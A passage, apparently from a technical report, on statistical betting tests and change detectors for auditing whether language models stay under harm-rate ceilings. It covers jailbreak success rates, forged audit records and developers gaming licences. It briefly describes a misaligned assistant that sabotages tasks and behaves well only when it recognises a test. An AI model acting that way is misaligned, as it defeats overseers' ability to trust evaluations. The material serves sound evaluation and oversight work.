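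Suppose the risky slice is in fact harmful 3% of the time. The true average is then 3 in 10,000, the same as the invented developer's. The auditor takes half the sample from the risky slice, so each risky prompt has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each other prompt a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 1.5% of draws now produce a harmful output, compared with 0.5% if the risky slice put the model exactly at the ceiling. The best stake is about 100. It triples the wealth at each harmful output from the risky slice and reduces it by 1% at each harmless output. The growth rate per prompt is

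0.015 ln 3 + 0.985 ln(0.985/0.995) ≈ 0.0065

and ln 20 divided by this is about 460 prompts. Uniform sampling needs 23,000. Both tests see about seven harmful outputs, but the auditor who oversamples the risky slice finds them 50 times as fast. The other half of the sample acts as a safeguard. A single harmful output there, where the auditor expected none, would multiply the wealth by about 200 and end the test.

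Within each slice, the prompts must be random draws from real requests. An auditor who writes new weapons prompts is sampling from a different population, and no weight can correct for that.

### What the auditor can leave out

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, derive a condition for leaving prompts out. Their estimate starts from a prediction for each prompt and corrects it with the observed outcomes. To show that an average is above some limit, the tester must give every prompt whose outcome could fall below its prediction a positive probability of being selected. A plain count of harms in effect predicts zero for every prompt, and no outcome can be lower than zero, so the condition allows the tester to leave out any prompt.

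An auditor trying to refute a ceiling can therefore skip the safe slice. Each risky prompt then has a weight of 0.01, and about 230 prompts are enough. This weight also corrects the earlier false alarm, because if the risky slice produces harmful outputs 1% of the time, the reweighted average is again exactly 1 in 10,000 and the false-alarm probability is back below 5%. An auditor who wants to support the ceiling cannot skip anything substantial, since the omitted requests might be the harmful ones.

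Large weights also make it harder to support a ceiling. If a rarely drawn prompt could cause a large loss for the bettor, every bet has to be small enough to survive it. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this effect in tests that estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling beat more elaborate rules. Refuting a ceiling requires a lower bound on the average, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) explains that this bound is valid even if nobody knows how large the weights can get.

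Zhou, Xie and Liu saw this problem when they compared the accuracy of old and new model versions, using an AI judge to predict the outcomes. Neyman allocation, the standard way to minimise the variance of an estimate, rarely samples prompts the judge is confident about, and it needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own rule samples each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed fewer labels than any other method they tried. An auditor with only a rough idea of where the harms are can sensibly split the sample evenly between risky and ordinary requests, because no weight then exceeds 2.

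Hait calculates that if an auditor needs a valid interval for each of J equal slices and builds the overall average from them, the number of prompts required rises roughly J-fold in an idealised case. A regulator who cares only about the average should therefore test it directly.

### When the slice's share is unknown

The weights contain the slice's share of traffic, so a wrong share can lead to a wrong verdict, however many prompts the auditor runs. Suppose the auditor believes that risky requests make up 1% of traffic, but the real figure is 0.3%. If 3% of responses in the slice are harmful, the true average is 0.9 in 10,000 and the claim is true, but the auditor rejects it after about 460 prompts. If the real share were 4% and the slice's harm rate were 0.9%, the true average would be 3.6 in 10,000, but the auditor would calculate 0.9 and the test would probably never reject the claim.

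Outside auditors are especially exposed because they cannot see the traffic. If the developer tells them the share of risky requests, it supplies a number that its own verdict depends on. It is better to have someone independent count the risky requests in a random sample of traffic. If 100 out of 10,000 are risky, the share is at least 0.8% with 97.5% confidence. The auditor can use 0.8% in the weight and allot the remaining 2.5% of false-alarm probability to the bet, which raises the threshold from 20 to 40. The test then takes about 830 prompts instead of 460, still far fewer than 23,000.

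Hait extends this to a range of possible traffic mixes. The auditor runs one test at each extreme of the range and rejects the claim only if every test rejects it. None of the tests needs a stricter threshold.

### Which claim should a developer make?

The traffic average is the natural quantity to limit for harms that matter in large numbers, such as rude or misleading replies. It describes what users encounter and translates directly into a number of harmful replies per day, and a developer can estimate it from its own logs. But an attacker does not send a random sample of everyone's requests. If the harm is a workable recipe for a chemical weapon, one success may be enough, so a low average provides little reassurance.

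The every-input claim covers attackers, but at a ceiling like 1 in 10,000 it is false for every model that attackers have seriously tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In reports dated November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition that month, attackers broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts, which is 30 times the ceiling, and the least resistant in 11.4%.

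These rates are averages over attacks instead of ordinary traffic. All 157,308 breaks came from 1,179 of the competition's 4,508 participants. The best attackers therefore did better than the published rates suggest, and the worst input must be at least as bad as the average.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

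| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6,900 |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 231 |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 50 |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 12 |

So a rate as low as 1.4% gives an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are not so simply independent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between harmful requests. An average of 1.4% could mean that every request succeeds 1.4% of the time, or that 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a request 50 times achieves no more than sending it once.

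Variation of this kind always makes the chance of success over repeated attempts lower than the simple formula predicts. If success rates are as skewed as in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations (a beta distribution with first parameter 0.4), an average success rate of 1.4% per attempt gives a 34% chance of at least one success within 50 attempts. The shortfall was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in coding tasks. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten, whereas ten independent attempts would give 38%. Neither calculation gives an upper bound for an attacker who learns from failures or switches to a new method.

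A single-attempt rate can even rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method against GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Measuring more attempts per request helps a lot. Their method used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

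Developers have not agreed on what to report. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 gives resistance to a single attempt. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how long a skilled team needs to break a model. The speaker calls this a rough metric, but it does reflect the effort an attack takes.

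A claim about one model can't cover the public's whole exposure, because attackers can use other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four frontier models. The two weakest had hundreds of reliable jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), and the two strongest had none.

A developer can make both kinds of claim, but they need different ceilings and probably different units. For harms where one success is enough, a sensible unit is a whole campaign, such as 50 attempts by one attacker, with a ceiling on each campaign's probability of success, whoever runs it. The validity result still holds because the ceiling applies to every attacker. If half of all campaigns succeed, as a 1.4% success rate per attempt would imply if attempts were independent, a test of a 10% ceiling needs fewer than ten campaigns on average.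 A claim of this kind is modest enough to be true but still informative about attackers.

### When the developer responds to the rule

A developer can also choose which model to deploy with the rule in mind. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a regulator who sees only a model's behaviour. Each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which lets it earn up to a capped amount depending on how its model behaves. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to stay out because it expects no profit, and every compliant provider to find a licence from which it expects a profit.

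They prove that such a set of licences exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of outcomes form a closed convex set. "Convex" means any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit has to count as non-compliant.

Convexity is necessary because a provider can send each request to one of two models at random. Its expected earnings are then a weighted average of what it would earn with each model. If neither model would recover the entry fee, neither would the mixture. The regulator must therefore either keep out a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one if the rule counts a mixture of two non-compliant models as compliant.

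A single ceiling on an average passes this test, because if two models both have harm rates of at least p0, so does any mixture of them. A list of ceilings usually fails it. Suppose a rule allows at most 2 violent and 2 cybercrime-related outputs in 10,000. Model A produces 3 violent outputs and no cybercrime-related ones, and model B does the reverse. Both break the rule, but an even mixture produces 1.5 of each and complies. Singh and colleagues regard this as evasion, since neither model has improved. One could reply that users of the mixture see rates below both ceilings. The regulator cannot use these licences to admit the mixture while excluding both models.

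The regulator can restore convexity by also banning all mixtures of non-compliant models. If each kind of harm has its own ceiling, this means dividing each rate by its ceiling and requiring the sum to be below 1. This rule is very strict when there are many kinds of harm. With 20 categories, a model at a tenth of every ceiling would fail, because its sum is 2. A single ceiling on a weighted total of harms avoids the problem, but the regulator then has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how many insults are as bad as one piece of working malware.

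An every-input claim is the longest possible list of ceilings, with one for each input. Singh and colleagues use a closely related measure, accuracy on the worst-served group, as an example of a non-convex rule. The every-input claim is therefore the easier claim to refute safely and the harder one to enforce through licences.

However, the theorem's argument about mixtures relies on expected earnings being a plain average over the model's outcomes, as they are if the regulator settles the licence on one output at a time. A regulator who waits for a long record, and pays only if the model passes a separate test for each ceiling, can distinguish the mixture from models A and B unless their rates are close to the ceilings.

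For a single ceiling, the licence can be the supporting bet described earlier. The entry fee is the developer's initial stake. The developer chooses how much to bet on its own rate being below p0 and keeps the winnings up to the cap. If the cap is 20 times the fee, a non-compliant developer has at most a 5% chance of reaching it. The scheme relies on developers knowing their own harm rates and caring about expected profit. A developer that expects to gain enough elsewhere from a harmful model may accept the loss.

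### Forged and altered records

Ville's inequality protects a developer from hostile inputs but not from fake records. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested attacks with fake records on real votes from 2023 and 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When an attacker added 400 forged votes in one burst, an ordinary betting test certified a false ranking of two models 99% of the time.

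Their remedy is to attach to each verdict the number of corrupted records it can withstand. One record can multiply the wealth by at most a known factor m. If the wealth is W, then b corrupted records cannot explain the result as long as W/m^b is still at least 1/α. The tolerance is therefore the largest whole number b with

b ≤ ln(αW) / ln m

With probability at least 1 − α, the verdict is correct at every time when the number of corrupted records is within the published tolerance. This holds even if the attacker watches the tolerance change and chooses when to corrupt records, and the method needs no advance limit on the number of fakes. In the replays with 400 forged votes, the method certified a false ranking about 1% of the time.

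On Chatbot Arena, altering a genuine vote does about twice as much damage as forging a new one, because it removes a loss and adds a win. Clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes and half as many altered ones, while the closest of four pairs withstood about 200. In a test of harm rates, altering a record does almost the same damage as forging one. Either way, the fake harmful record triples the bettor's wealth, and the harmless record that an alteration removes would have reduced it by only 0.02%. For the test to withstand ten fake harmful records, the wealth must reach 20 × 3^10, or about 1.2 million, which takes about 108,000 replies instead of 23,000 for the invented developer.

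A developer trying to support its own claim is instead tempted to hide harmful outputs, and the same reasoning applies with the bet reversed. With the cautious bet on a rate of half the ceiling, each hidden harmful output leaves the wealth twice as high as it should be, so a verdict that withstands ten of them needs about 650,000 outputs instead of 195,000. The boldest bet stakes everything on each output being harmless, so it cannot tolerate even one hidden harmful output, which can conceal a total loss.

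Khosravi and Huo also calculate how much selection, which needs no fake records, raises the threshold. A developer that privately tests V variants and publishes the best variant's result must multiply the threshold by V. They cite a developer that tested 27 variants before publishing, which would raise the threshold from 20 to 540. A regulator can apply this correction only if the developer registers its variants in advance.

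### Conditions the test did not cover

Even genuine records describe only the conditions in which the tester collected them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned (pursues aims its developer did not intend) at 50%, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1% of tasks. If no test shows sabotage, its estimate of the chance of misalignment falls below 1 in 20,000.

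That calculation assumes the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned assistant could recognise every test and behave well in it, a clean record would be equally likely whether or not the assistant was misaligned, so the odds would stay even. Software without any intelligence did something similar in Volkswagen's diesel cars, detecting emissions tests and switching the cars to a cleaner mode.

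An auditor who reaches a model through a programming interface, without the consumer product's filters, measures the harm rate of the unfiltered version. The conditional rate p_t refers to the circumstances in which output t appeared. The verdict therefore applies to live use only if the tester collects the outputs from live use or has separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

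## When the harm rate changes over time or between deployments

A deployed model's harm rate rarely stays constant, because its users, its tools and the model itself all change. The betting test remains valid when the rate changes, but it can become very slow, and a rejection supports a weaker conclusion than many readers would expect.

### What a rejection means when the rate moves

Suppose a chatbot alternates between quiet weeks, when none of its outputs are harmful, and busy weeks, when 2 in 10,000 are. Every week has the same number of outputs, and the first week is quiet. The running average of the harm rate reaches 1 in 10,000 at the end of each busy week but never exceeds it, so a claim that the running average stays at or below 1 in 10,000 is true.

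A bettor who knows which weeks will be busy stakes nothing in quiet weeks and bets on a rate of 2 in 10,000 in busy ones. The bettor's wealth doesn't change in quiet weeks, so it reaches 20 after about 78,000 busy-week outputs, the same number it would need if the rate were always 2 in 10,000. The rejection is correct because the basic test checks whether the conditional rate was at most p0 at every moment, and it exceeded p0 in busy weeks.

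The rejection shows only that the harm rate was too high at some time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* has a similar example, in which one forecaster is slightly better than another every seventh day and much worse on the other six. Rejecting the hypothesis that the first forecaster is never better doesn't show which of the two to trust overall.

If a developer claimed an average rate, the claim holds here, even though a user in a busy week faces a harm rate twice the claimed ceiling. A sensible compromise would be to claim an average for each calendar month, so that a developer could not offset a bad month with good ones.

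### Testing the running average

The running average is a moving target, so the tester needs a confidence sequence that follows it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed one that requires neither independent outputs nor a constant rate. With N harmful outputs among t, and harms rare, their 95% formula is approximately

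N/t ± [1.7 √(N (ln ln 2N + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2N + 13] / t

The tester rejects the running-average claim when the lower end rises above p0. For the invented developer, whose true rate is 3 in 10,000, rejection takes about 270,000 outputs, some 80 of them harmful. The likelihood-ratio bet needed 23,000 outputs, seven of them harmful.

Howard and colleagues report that their method less than doubles the width of an ordinary interval, but that comparison doesn't apply to rare harms, because the formula has to work for any measurement between 0 and 1 and its fixed terms dominate while harms are few. The lower end of the interval stays at zero until about the 44th harmful output.

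Several later methods are tighter in some settings. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) gives only a lower bound, which is enough to refute a claimed ceiling on the harm rate, and it improves on an earlier method from Howard's group whenever the variance is finite. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) deals with rare misses by forecasters. In that setting, its default spread of stakes puts most of its weight far from the best stake, but tuning the stakes on early data corrects this.

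Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, recommend a confidence sequence that was the tightest explicit formula they found for changing averages, up to about a million observations. It is poorly suited to rare harms. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, its long-run width, by their expression, is nearly four times what the variance alone would require.

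Because each output is either harmful or not, there is a much cheaper method, which is to forbid the bettor to change the stake. Suppose each harmful output triples the bettor's money and each harmless one leaves it alone, in return for a price paid at every output. The fair price for output t is a factor of 1 + 2p_t, the expected multiple. The bettor doesn't know p_t and pays 1 + 2p0 every time, which is too little when the rate is high and too much when it is low. But for a given average rate, the product of the fair prices is largest when all the rates are equal. If the running average is at most p0, then

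(1 + 2p_1)(1 + 2p_2)…(1 + 2p_t) ≤ (1 + 2p0)^t

so the bettor has paid at least the fair price overall, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This is practically the same bet as the one for 3 in 10,000, so at a steady rate of 3 in 10,000 it still needs only about 23,000 outputs. The calendar bettor gets round the argument by paying only in busy weeks.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound that holds at all times with 95% probability. The running average is above

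(N ln 3 − ln 20) / (2t)

With 15 harmful outputs among 50,000, the lower bound is 1.35 in 10,000, whereas the interval from the general formula would start at zero. With a single fixed stake, however, the bound never converges to the true value. If the rate stays at 3 in 10,000, the bound levels off at about 1.65 in 10,000. A mixture of accounts with different constant stakes solves this.

A test of the running average is no slower than a test of the rate at every moment if the harm rate exceeds the claimed rate from the start, but it is slower if the excess begins after a long good record. In *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026) found that the running-average test reached decisions later in their own application.

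### How a good record hides a rise

Suppose a model produces a million outputs at half the ceiling, 0.5 in 10,000, and an update then raises its rate to 3 in 10,000. A bettor who has staked for 3 in 10,000 all along has by then tripled the wealth about 50 times and lost 0.02% of it a million times. The logarithm of the wealth is now about

50 ln 3 − 1,000,000 × 0.0002 ≈ −145

so the bettor holds about 10^−63 of the original unit. To reach 20, the logarithm has to rise by 148, and at 0.00013 per output that takes about 1.1 million further outputs. A bettor starting afresh at the update would need 23,000. For a tester who grades 10,000 outputs a day, the difference is between 114 days and just over two.

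Part of this delay is unavoidable if the developer made the running-average claim, because the average doesn't pass the ceiling until 250,000 outputs after the update. If the developer instead claimed that the rate never exceeds the ceiling, the delay comes entirely from a poor choice of bets. A more cautious bettor, who estimates the rate from all past outputs and bets only when the estimate exceeds the ceiling, keeps the money but also doesn't bet during those 250,000 outputs.

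A test may never detect a breach that ends. If the rate returns to exactly p0 after the breach, the total excess stays fixed as the number of outputs n grows, so the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Durand and Wintenberger proved that the betting test never rejects on some data streams whose average excess shrinks this way.

### Keeping money for later

A tester can prepare for a late rise in the harm rate by setting some of the betting money aside. Suppose the tester opens one account at the start and another after every 10,000 outputs, and gives account number k a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the initial unit. The shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The total across accounts is still the wealth of a single bettor, so the 5% limit on false alarms covers the whole life of the product.

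The account opened after a million outputs is number 101 and starts with about 1/10,300. It has to grow its money about 206,000-fold, which takes about 94,000 outputs at the new rate instead of 1.1 million. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the delay with this approach typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the rise came after ten million outputs, detection would take about 130,000 more.

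A simpler approach is to restart the test every month with a fresh unit and the same threshold of 20. This makes the test fast again, but each restart adds up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over twelve independent tests could reach 46%. Halving the permitted probability at every restart keeps the total below 5%, but each halving doubles the threshold, which adds about 5,300 outputs to the number a test needs.

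### Change detectors

A change detector drops the lifetime limit on false alarms in exchange for a delay that doesn't grow with the product's age. In the version that Shin and colleagues call an e-detector, a new bettor with 1 unit arrives at every output, and the detector adds up everyone's money. Let L_t be the factor by which output t multiplies a bettor's wealth, which in the running example is 3 for a harmful output and 0.9998 for a harmless one. The total M starts at 0 and follows

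M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

so the tester never has to track the bettors separately.

The tester raises an alarm when M, the bettors' total, reaches a threshold b. As long as the conditional rate stays at or below the ceiling, no bettor gains on average. Bettors bring in one unit per output, so the expected value of M at any stopping time is at most the expected number of outputs. M is at least b at the alarm, so the expected number of outputs before a false alarm, called the *average run length*, is also at least b.

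Suppose the tester grades 10,000 outputs a day and will accept an average of one false alarm every ten years. Then b is 36.5 million. Even if no harmful output ever appears, M settles at about 5,000, where the money coming in balances the losses. When the rate rises to 3 in 10,000, M has to grow by a factor of at most 7,300 to reach b, which takes about 69,000 outputs.

The table compares the methods when the harm rate rises from 0.5 to 3 in 10,000 after a million outputs, ignoring the final jump past the threshold.

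| Method | Limit on false alarms | Average outputs to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One bettor from the start | 5% over the product's life | 1.1 million |
| New account every 10,000 outputs | 5% over the product's life | at most 94,000 |
| Sum of bettors, b = 36.5 million | one in ten years on average | at most 69,000 |
| Bettor who starts exactly at the rise | 5% for that one test | 23,000 |

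A close relative, based on the classical CUSUM chart that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps only the richest bettor:

M_t = L_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1)

With the same threshold, the CUSUM chart always reacts later than the sum, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the rate may vary before the change and nobody can calculate a better threshold. For a ceiling on a yes-or-no harm, however, a tester with a constant stake can calculate one by simulating the chart at a rate of exactly p0 and choosing the threshold that gives the desired run length. Simulating at p0 is enough because any lower rate can only delay false alarms.

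The tester also has to guess the size of the rise. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the tester can run several with different stakes and watch their average. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved that as b grows, no detector's worst average delay can fall below roughly ln b divided by the growth rate of the best bet. They also built a detector that reaches this limit without knowing the new rate. The limit is informative only for very large b. At b = 36.5 million, the limit is 134,000 outputs, but the sum of bettors detects the rise sooner because it already holds thousands of units when the rise begins.

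These detectors need a maximum harm rate to test against. If the developer hasn't stated one, a tester can still check whether the rate has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) does this by running a detector against each possible constant behaviour and tracking the smallest total, so an alarm means that no constant behaviour fits the data.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

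A lifetime limit of 5% on false alarms means that at least 95 of 100 honest developers would never face one, whereas an average run length of ten years allows all of them to face one eventually.

An average can also conceal a lot. A useless rule that raises an alarm immediately with probability one half, and otherwise waits twenty years, has an average run length of ten years. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors exclude such rules. If the claim is true, then

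P(false alarm within the first t outputs) ≤ t/b

With b at 36.5 million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% in the first year and below 1% in the first month. If the tester uses the data to decide how long to monitor, the chance of a false alarm is at most the expected number of outputs divided by b. Ramdas also proves that every alarm rule with this stronger property is an e-detector with a threshold. A regulator can therefore require an e-detector with a threshold without excluding any rule that has the property.

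Bounding the probability of an alarm by each fixed time t at t/b does not ensure an average run length of b. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives the example of a rule that picks its alarm time at random from the first b outputs. This rule satisfies the bound at every fixed t, but its average run length is only about half of b.

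The right guarantee depends on what follows an alarm. Xie suggests recalibration, an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback or suspension of a feature. Most of these are easy to reverse, so an occasional false alarm does little damage. A public finding that a developer's claim was false is hard to take back and calls for a lifetime limit on false alarms, or at least a separate test. A tester can run the detector and start a fresh betting test on new outputs when it raises an alarm. In the running example, the alarm and the confirmation together take at most about 92,000 outputs, roughly as many as the reserved accounts need. A false finding then requires both a false alarm and a wrong rejection by the new test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

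*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives a rule for when switching to a fallback is worthwhile. If the fallback is human work, its extra cost per task, divided by the harm of one failure, must be smaller than the resulting drop in the failure rate. A regulator who counts only the system's failures will favour withdrawing the system even when the fallback's extra cost exceeds the harm it prevents.

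### Several deployments at once

A developer may sell the same model as a medical assistant, a coding tool and a general chatbot in many countries. If one ceiling covers all these deployments together, their combined harm rate can stay below it even when one deployment's rate is above it. In an example from deVadoss, 1% of uses fail 15% of the time, three times the permitted 5%, and the rest fail 2% of the time. An audit of 400 cases drawn from all uses passes the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost every time. Passing is the correct verdict on the overall failure rate, which is about 2.1%.

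The auditor needs 312 cases from an acceptable small group to have an 80% chance of showing that the group meets its own ceiling. deVadoss concludes that the whole audit must contain 31,200 cases, because only one case in a hundred comes from the group. That holds if the auditor samples all traffic evenly. An auditor who can sample the group directly needs only 312 cases, and this difference is a reason to give auditors access to traffic labelled by use.

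Suppose a developer claims that ten deployments all comply with their separate ceilings, and a bettor plays against each deployment. The tester can combine the evidence by averaging the ten bettors' wealths or multiplying them.

| Wealth in the ten deployments | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in one, 0.1 in each of the others | about 100 | 0.000001 |
| 2 in each | 2 | 1,024 |

The tester can average the e-values from different deployments to detect a single bad deployment, or multiply them to detect a small excess in the harm rate that all the deployments share. The tester has to choose between these methods before seeing the data, or give each half the weight.

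Multiplying the day's results is also valid under fewer conditions than averaging them. If ten products share a faulty search tool, they may all produce harm on the same day. The ten harms are then largely one piece of evidence, and multiplying would count it ten times. Averaging stays valid however strongly the deployments depend on each other, provided that each one's harm rate is at most p0 given everything recorded on earlier days.

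Rejecting the joint claim doesn't show which deployments violate it. To identify them, the tester has to divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the deployments. With fifty equal shares, each threshold rises from 20 to 1,000, and detecting a rate of 3 in 10,000 takes about 53,000 outputs from a deployment instead of 23,000. The increase is modest because the number of outputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold.

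The shares don't have to be equal. If the medical assistant gets 4% and the other 49 deployments divide the remaining 1%, the assistant needs about 25,000 outputs and each of the others about 66,000. deVadoss would let the firm allocate the shares. His tests certify compliance, so an error means certifying a product that doesn't comply, and a firm would give the largest shares to the products it most wants certified. In a test designed to refute the claim, the firm would have an incentive to give the smallest share to the product it trusts least, so the tester should allocate the shares.

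A regulator who can tolerate a few wrong accusations in a long list can use a less strict rule called e-BH. With K deployments, the regulator finds the largest k for which the k deployments with the highest wealth each have at least 20K/k, and accuses those k. This keeps the expected share of wrong accusations at or below 5%. If five of the fifty deployments breach the ceiling equally, each needs a wealth of 200 instead of 1,000.

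### Successive versions

Each new model version is also a new deployment, so a developer that releases one every month requests a new certificate each time. deVadoss simulated 24 successive certifications, with 400 test cases each and a 5% limit on the failure rate. About 30% of the versions were unacceptable, with a failure rate exactly at the limit.

| Permitted error at each certification | Acceptable versions certified | Runs with at least one false certificate |
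|---|---|---|
| Halved each time | 21% | 1% |
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% |

In *α-investing*, each certificate restores some of the error allowance. The method limits, roughly, the expected share of certificates that are false, which was under 3% in the simulation, but it does not guarantee that none are false. This limit is reasonable if one false certificate is tolerable, but hardly so for a harm that is unacceptable even once.

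Halving did so badly because every audit had a fixed size. After about fifteen rounds, the standard was so strict that hardly any result from 400 cases could meet it. A betting test that can keep sampling doesn't have this limit. By the 24th halving, it would need about 151,000 outputs to detect the hypothetical developer's breach, which is slow but still possible.

The proposal also has the regulator set a single allowance for each firm, so that developers don't get a fresh allowance for each product when they split one into many. This requires the regulator to know which products belong to which firm.

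### Declaring the mix of uses

To specify the population that a traffic average covers, deVadoss proposes that developers file a declared mix of uses, along with the ceiling, the system's exact configuration, an expiry date and a fallback. The claim would lapse if the configuration changed, the date passed or a monitor raised an alarm. He argues that, by contrast, the EU AI Act's conformity assessment takes place before a product goes on sale and again after a substantial modification, but includes neither a confidence level nor an expiry date.

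A developer gains by overstating the share of its traffic that comes from safe uses, because the auditor then samples mostly from those uses. The suggested deterrent is a penalty based on real traffic. For each real request, the regulator assigns 1 to the use that the request belongs to and 0 to all others, subtracts these values from the declared shares, and charges the developer the sum of the squared differences. The expected penalty is lowest when the developer declares the true shares.

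No finite penalty guarantees complete honesty. A small lie raises the chance of certification in proportion to its size, but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square, so some small lie usually benefits the developer. The penalty does limit how much excess harm a lie can hide. In 500 simulated cases with eight uses each, developers who faced no penalty told the truth in 2.4% of cases, and systems above the limit obtained certificates 46% of the time. When the penalty had ten times the weight of the certificate's value, systems above the limit obtained certificates 0.2% of the time, the same as under honest declarations. The simulations assume that developers calculate perfectly, and the scheme works only if someone other than the developer can see the real traffic.

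### New users or a changed model?

A declared mix lets an investigator trace a rise in the average harm rate to its source. In the earlier example, the average rose from 0.5 to 2 in 10,000 when weapons requests grew from 1% to 4% of traffic. It would have risen by the same amount if their share had stayed at 1% and their harm rate had gone from 5 to 20 in 1,000.

The overall harm rate can't distinguish the two cases, but separate tests can, and quickly. A bettor watching the share of weapons requests needs about 120 random requests to show that it has risen above 1%, without grading any replies. A bettor watching the harm rate within weapons requests needs about 230 weapons requests to show a rise. Both figures assume that the bettor guesses the size of the rise.

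The harm rate within a category can rise without any change to the model, since new users may be asking harder questions about weapons. An investigator can check this directly by sending the same stored prompts to the old and new versions several times each. If the new version produces harm more often, the model is at least partly responsible. If both versions produce it equally often on old prompts, and both produce it more often on recent ones, the change in prompts is responsible. This check works less well for long conversations, because users would have reacted differently to different replies. The investigator also needs a record of the whole configuration, because a change to a search tool or a refusal rule can raise the rate while the model stays the same.

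Whether a change in users excuses a higher harm rate depends first on what the developer claimed. An every-input claim covers any mix of inputs, so new users are no excuse. A traffic-average claim about the old mix may still be true after the mix changes. Hospitals face a similar question when a surgeon takes on sicker patients, and some adjust the surgeon's record for the patients' risk.

The comparison with surgery is too favourable to the developer. A developer decides where to sell, which users to admit and which requests to refuse, and it sees the traffic change before anyone else. It may also have caused the change, since people looking for harmful help will move to a model known for giving it. deVadoss leaves this case open, because a penalty for a wrong declaration could then punish the developer for drift that it didn't declare but may have caused.

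A fair rule would separate the question of whether the developer made a false claim from the question of whether it must now act. The developer would report one rate for the declared mix of requests and another for current traffic. If weapons requests grow to 4% and the model is unchanged, the rate for the declared mix stays at 0.5 in 10,000, while the rate for current traffic rises to 2 in 10,000. The developer's claim was therefore not false, but it no longer describes what users encounter, so the developer has to bring the current rate down or state a new ceiling.

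## Harm labels that are scarce, late or wrong

The tests described so far assume that the tester learns immediately, and without error, whether each output was harmful. In practice, people can read only a small share of a chatbot's replies, so another model usually does most of the grading. When harm is rare, that model's mistakes can determine the test's result.

### False flags can outnumber harms

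Suppose the developer's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 replies, the grader flags about 11 outputs on average, of which 0.9 are harmful and 10 are harmless. A bettor who counts every flag as a harm and sets stakes as if the rate were 3 in 10,000 would reject the developer's true claim within a few thousand replies, and would reject it almost as quickly if the model never produced a harmful output.

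The invented developer, whose true rate is 3 in 10,000, would get 12.7 flags per 10,000 replies, while a developer exactly at the ceiling would get 10.9. But the developer at the ceiling would also get 12.7 if the grader wrongly flagged 0.118% of harmless replies instead of 0.1%. A tester who relies on flags alone therefore needs to know the false-flag rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

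*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader's raw score overstates low rates and understates high ones. The grader in this example overstates harm rates below about 1% and understates rates above that.

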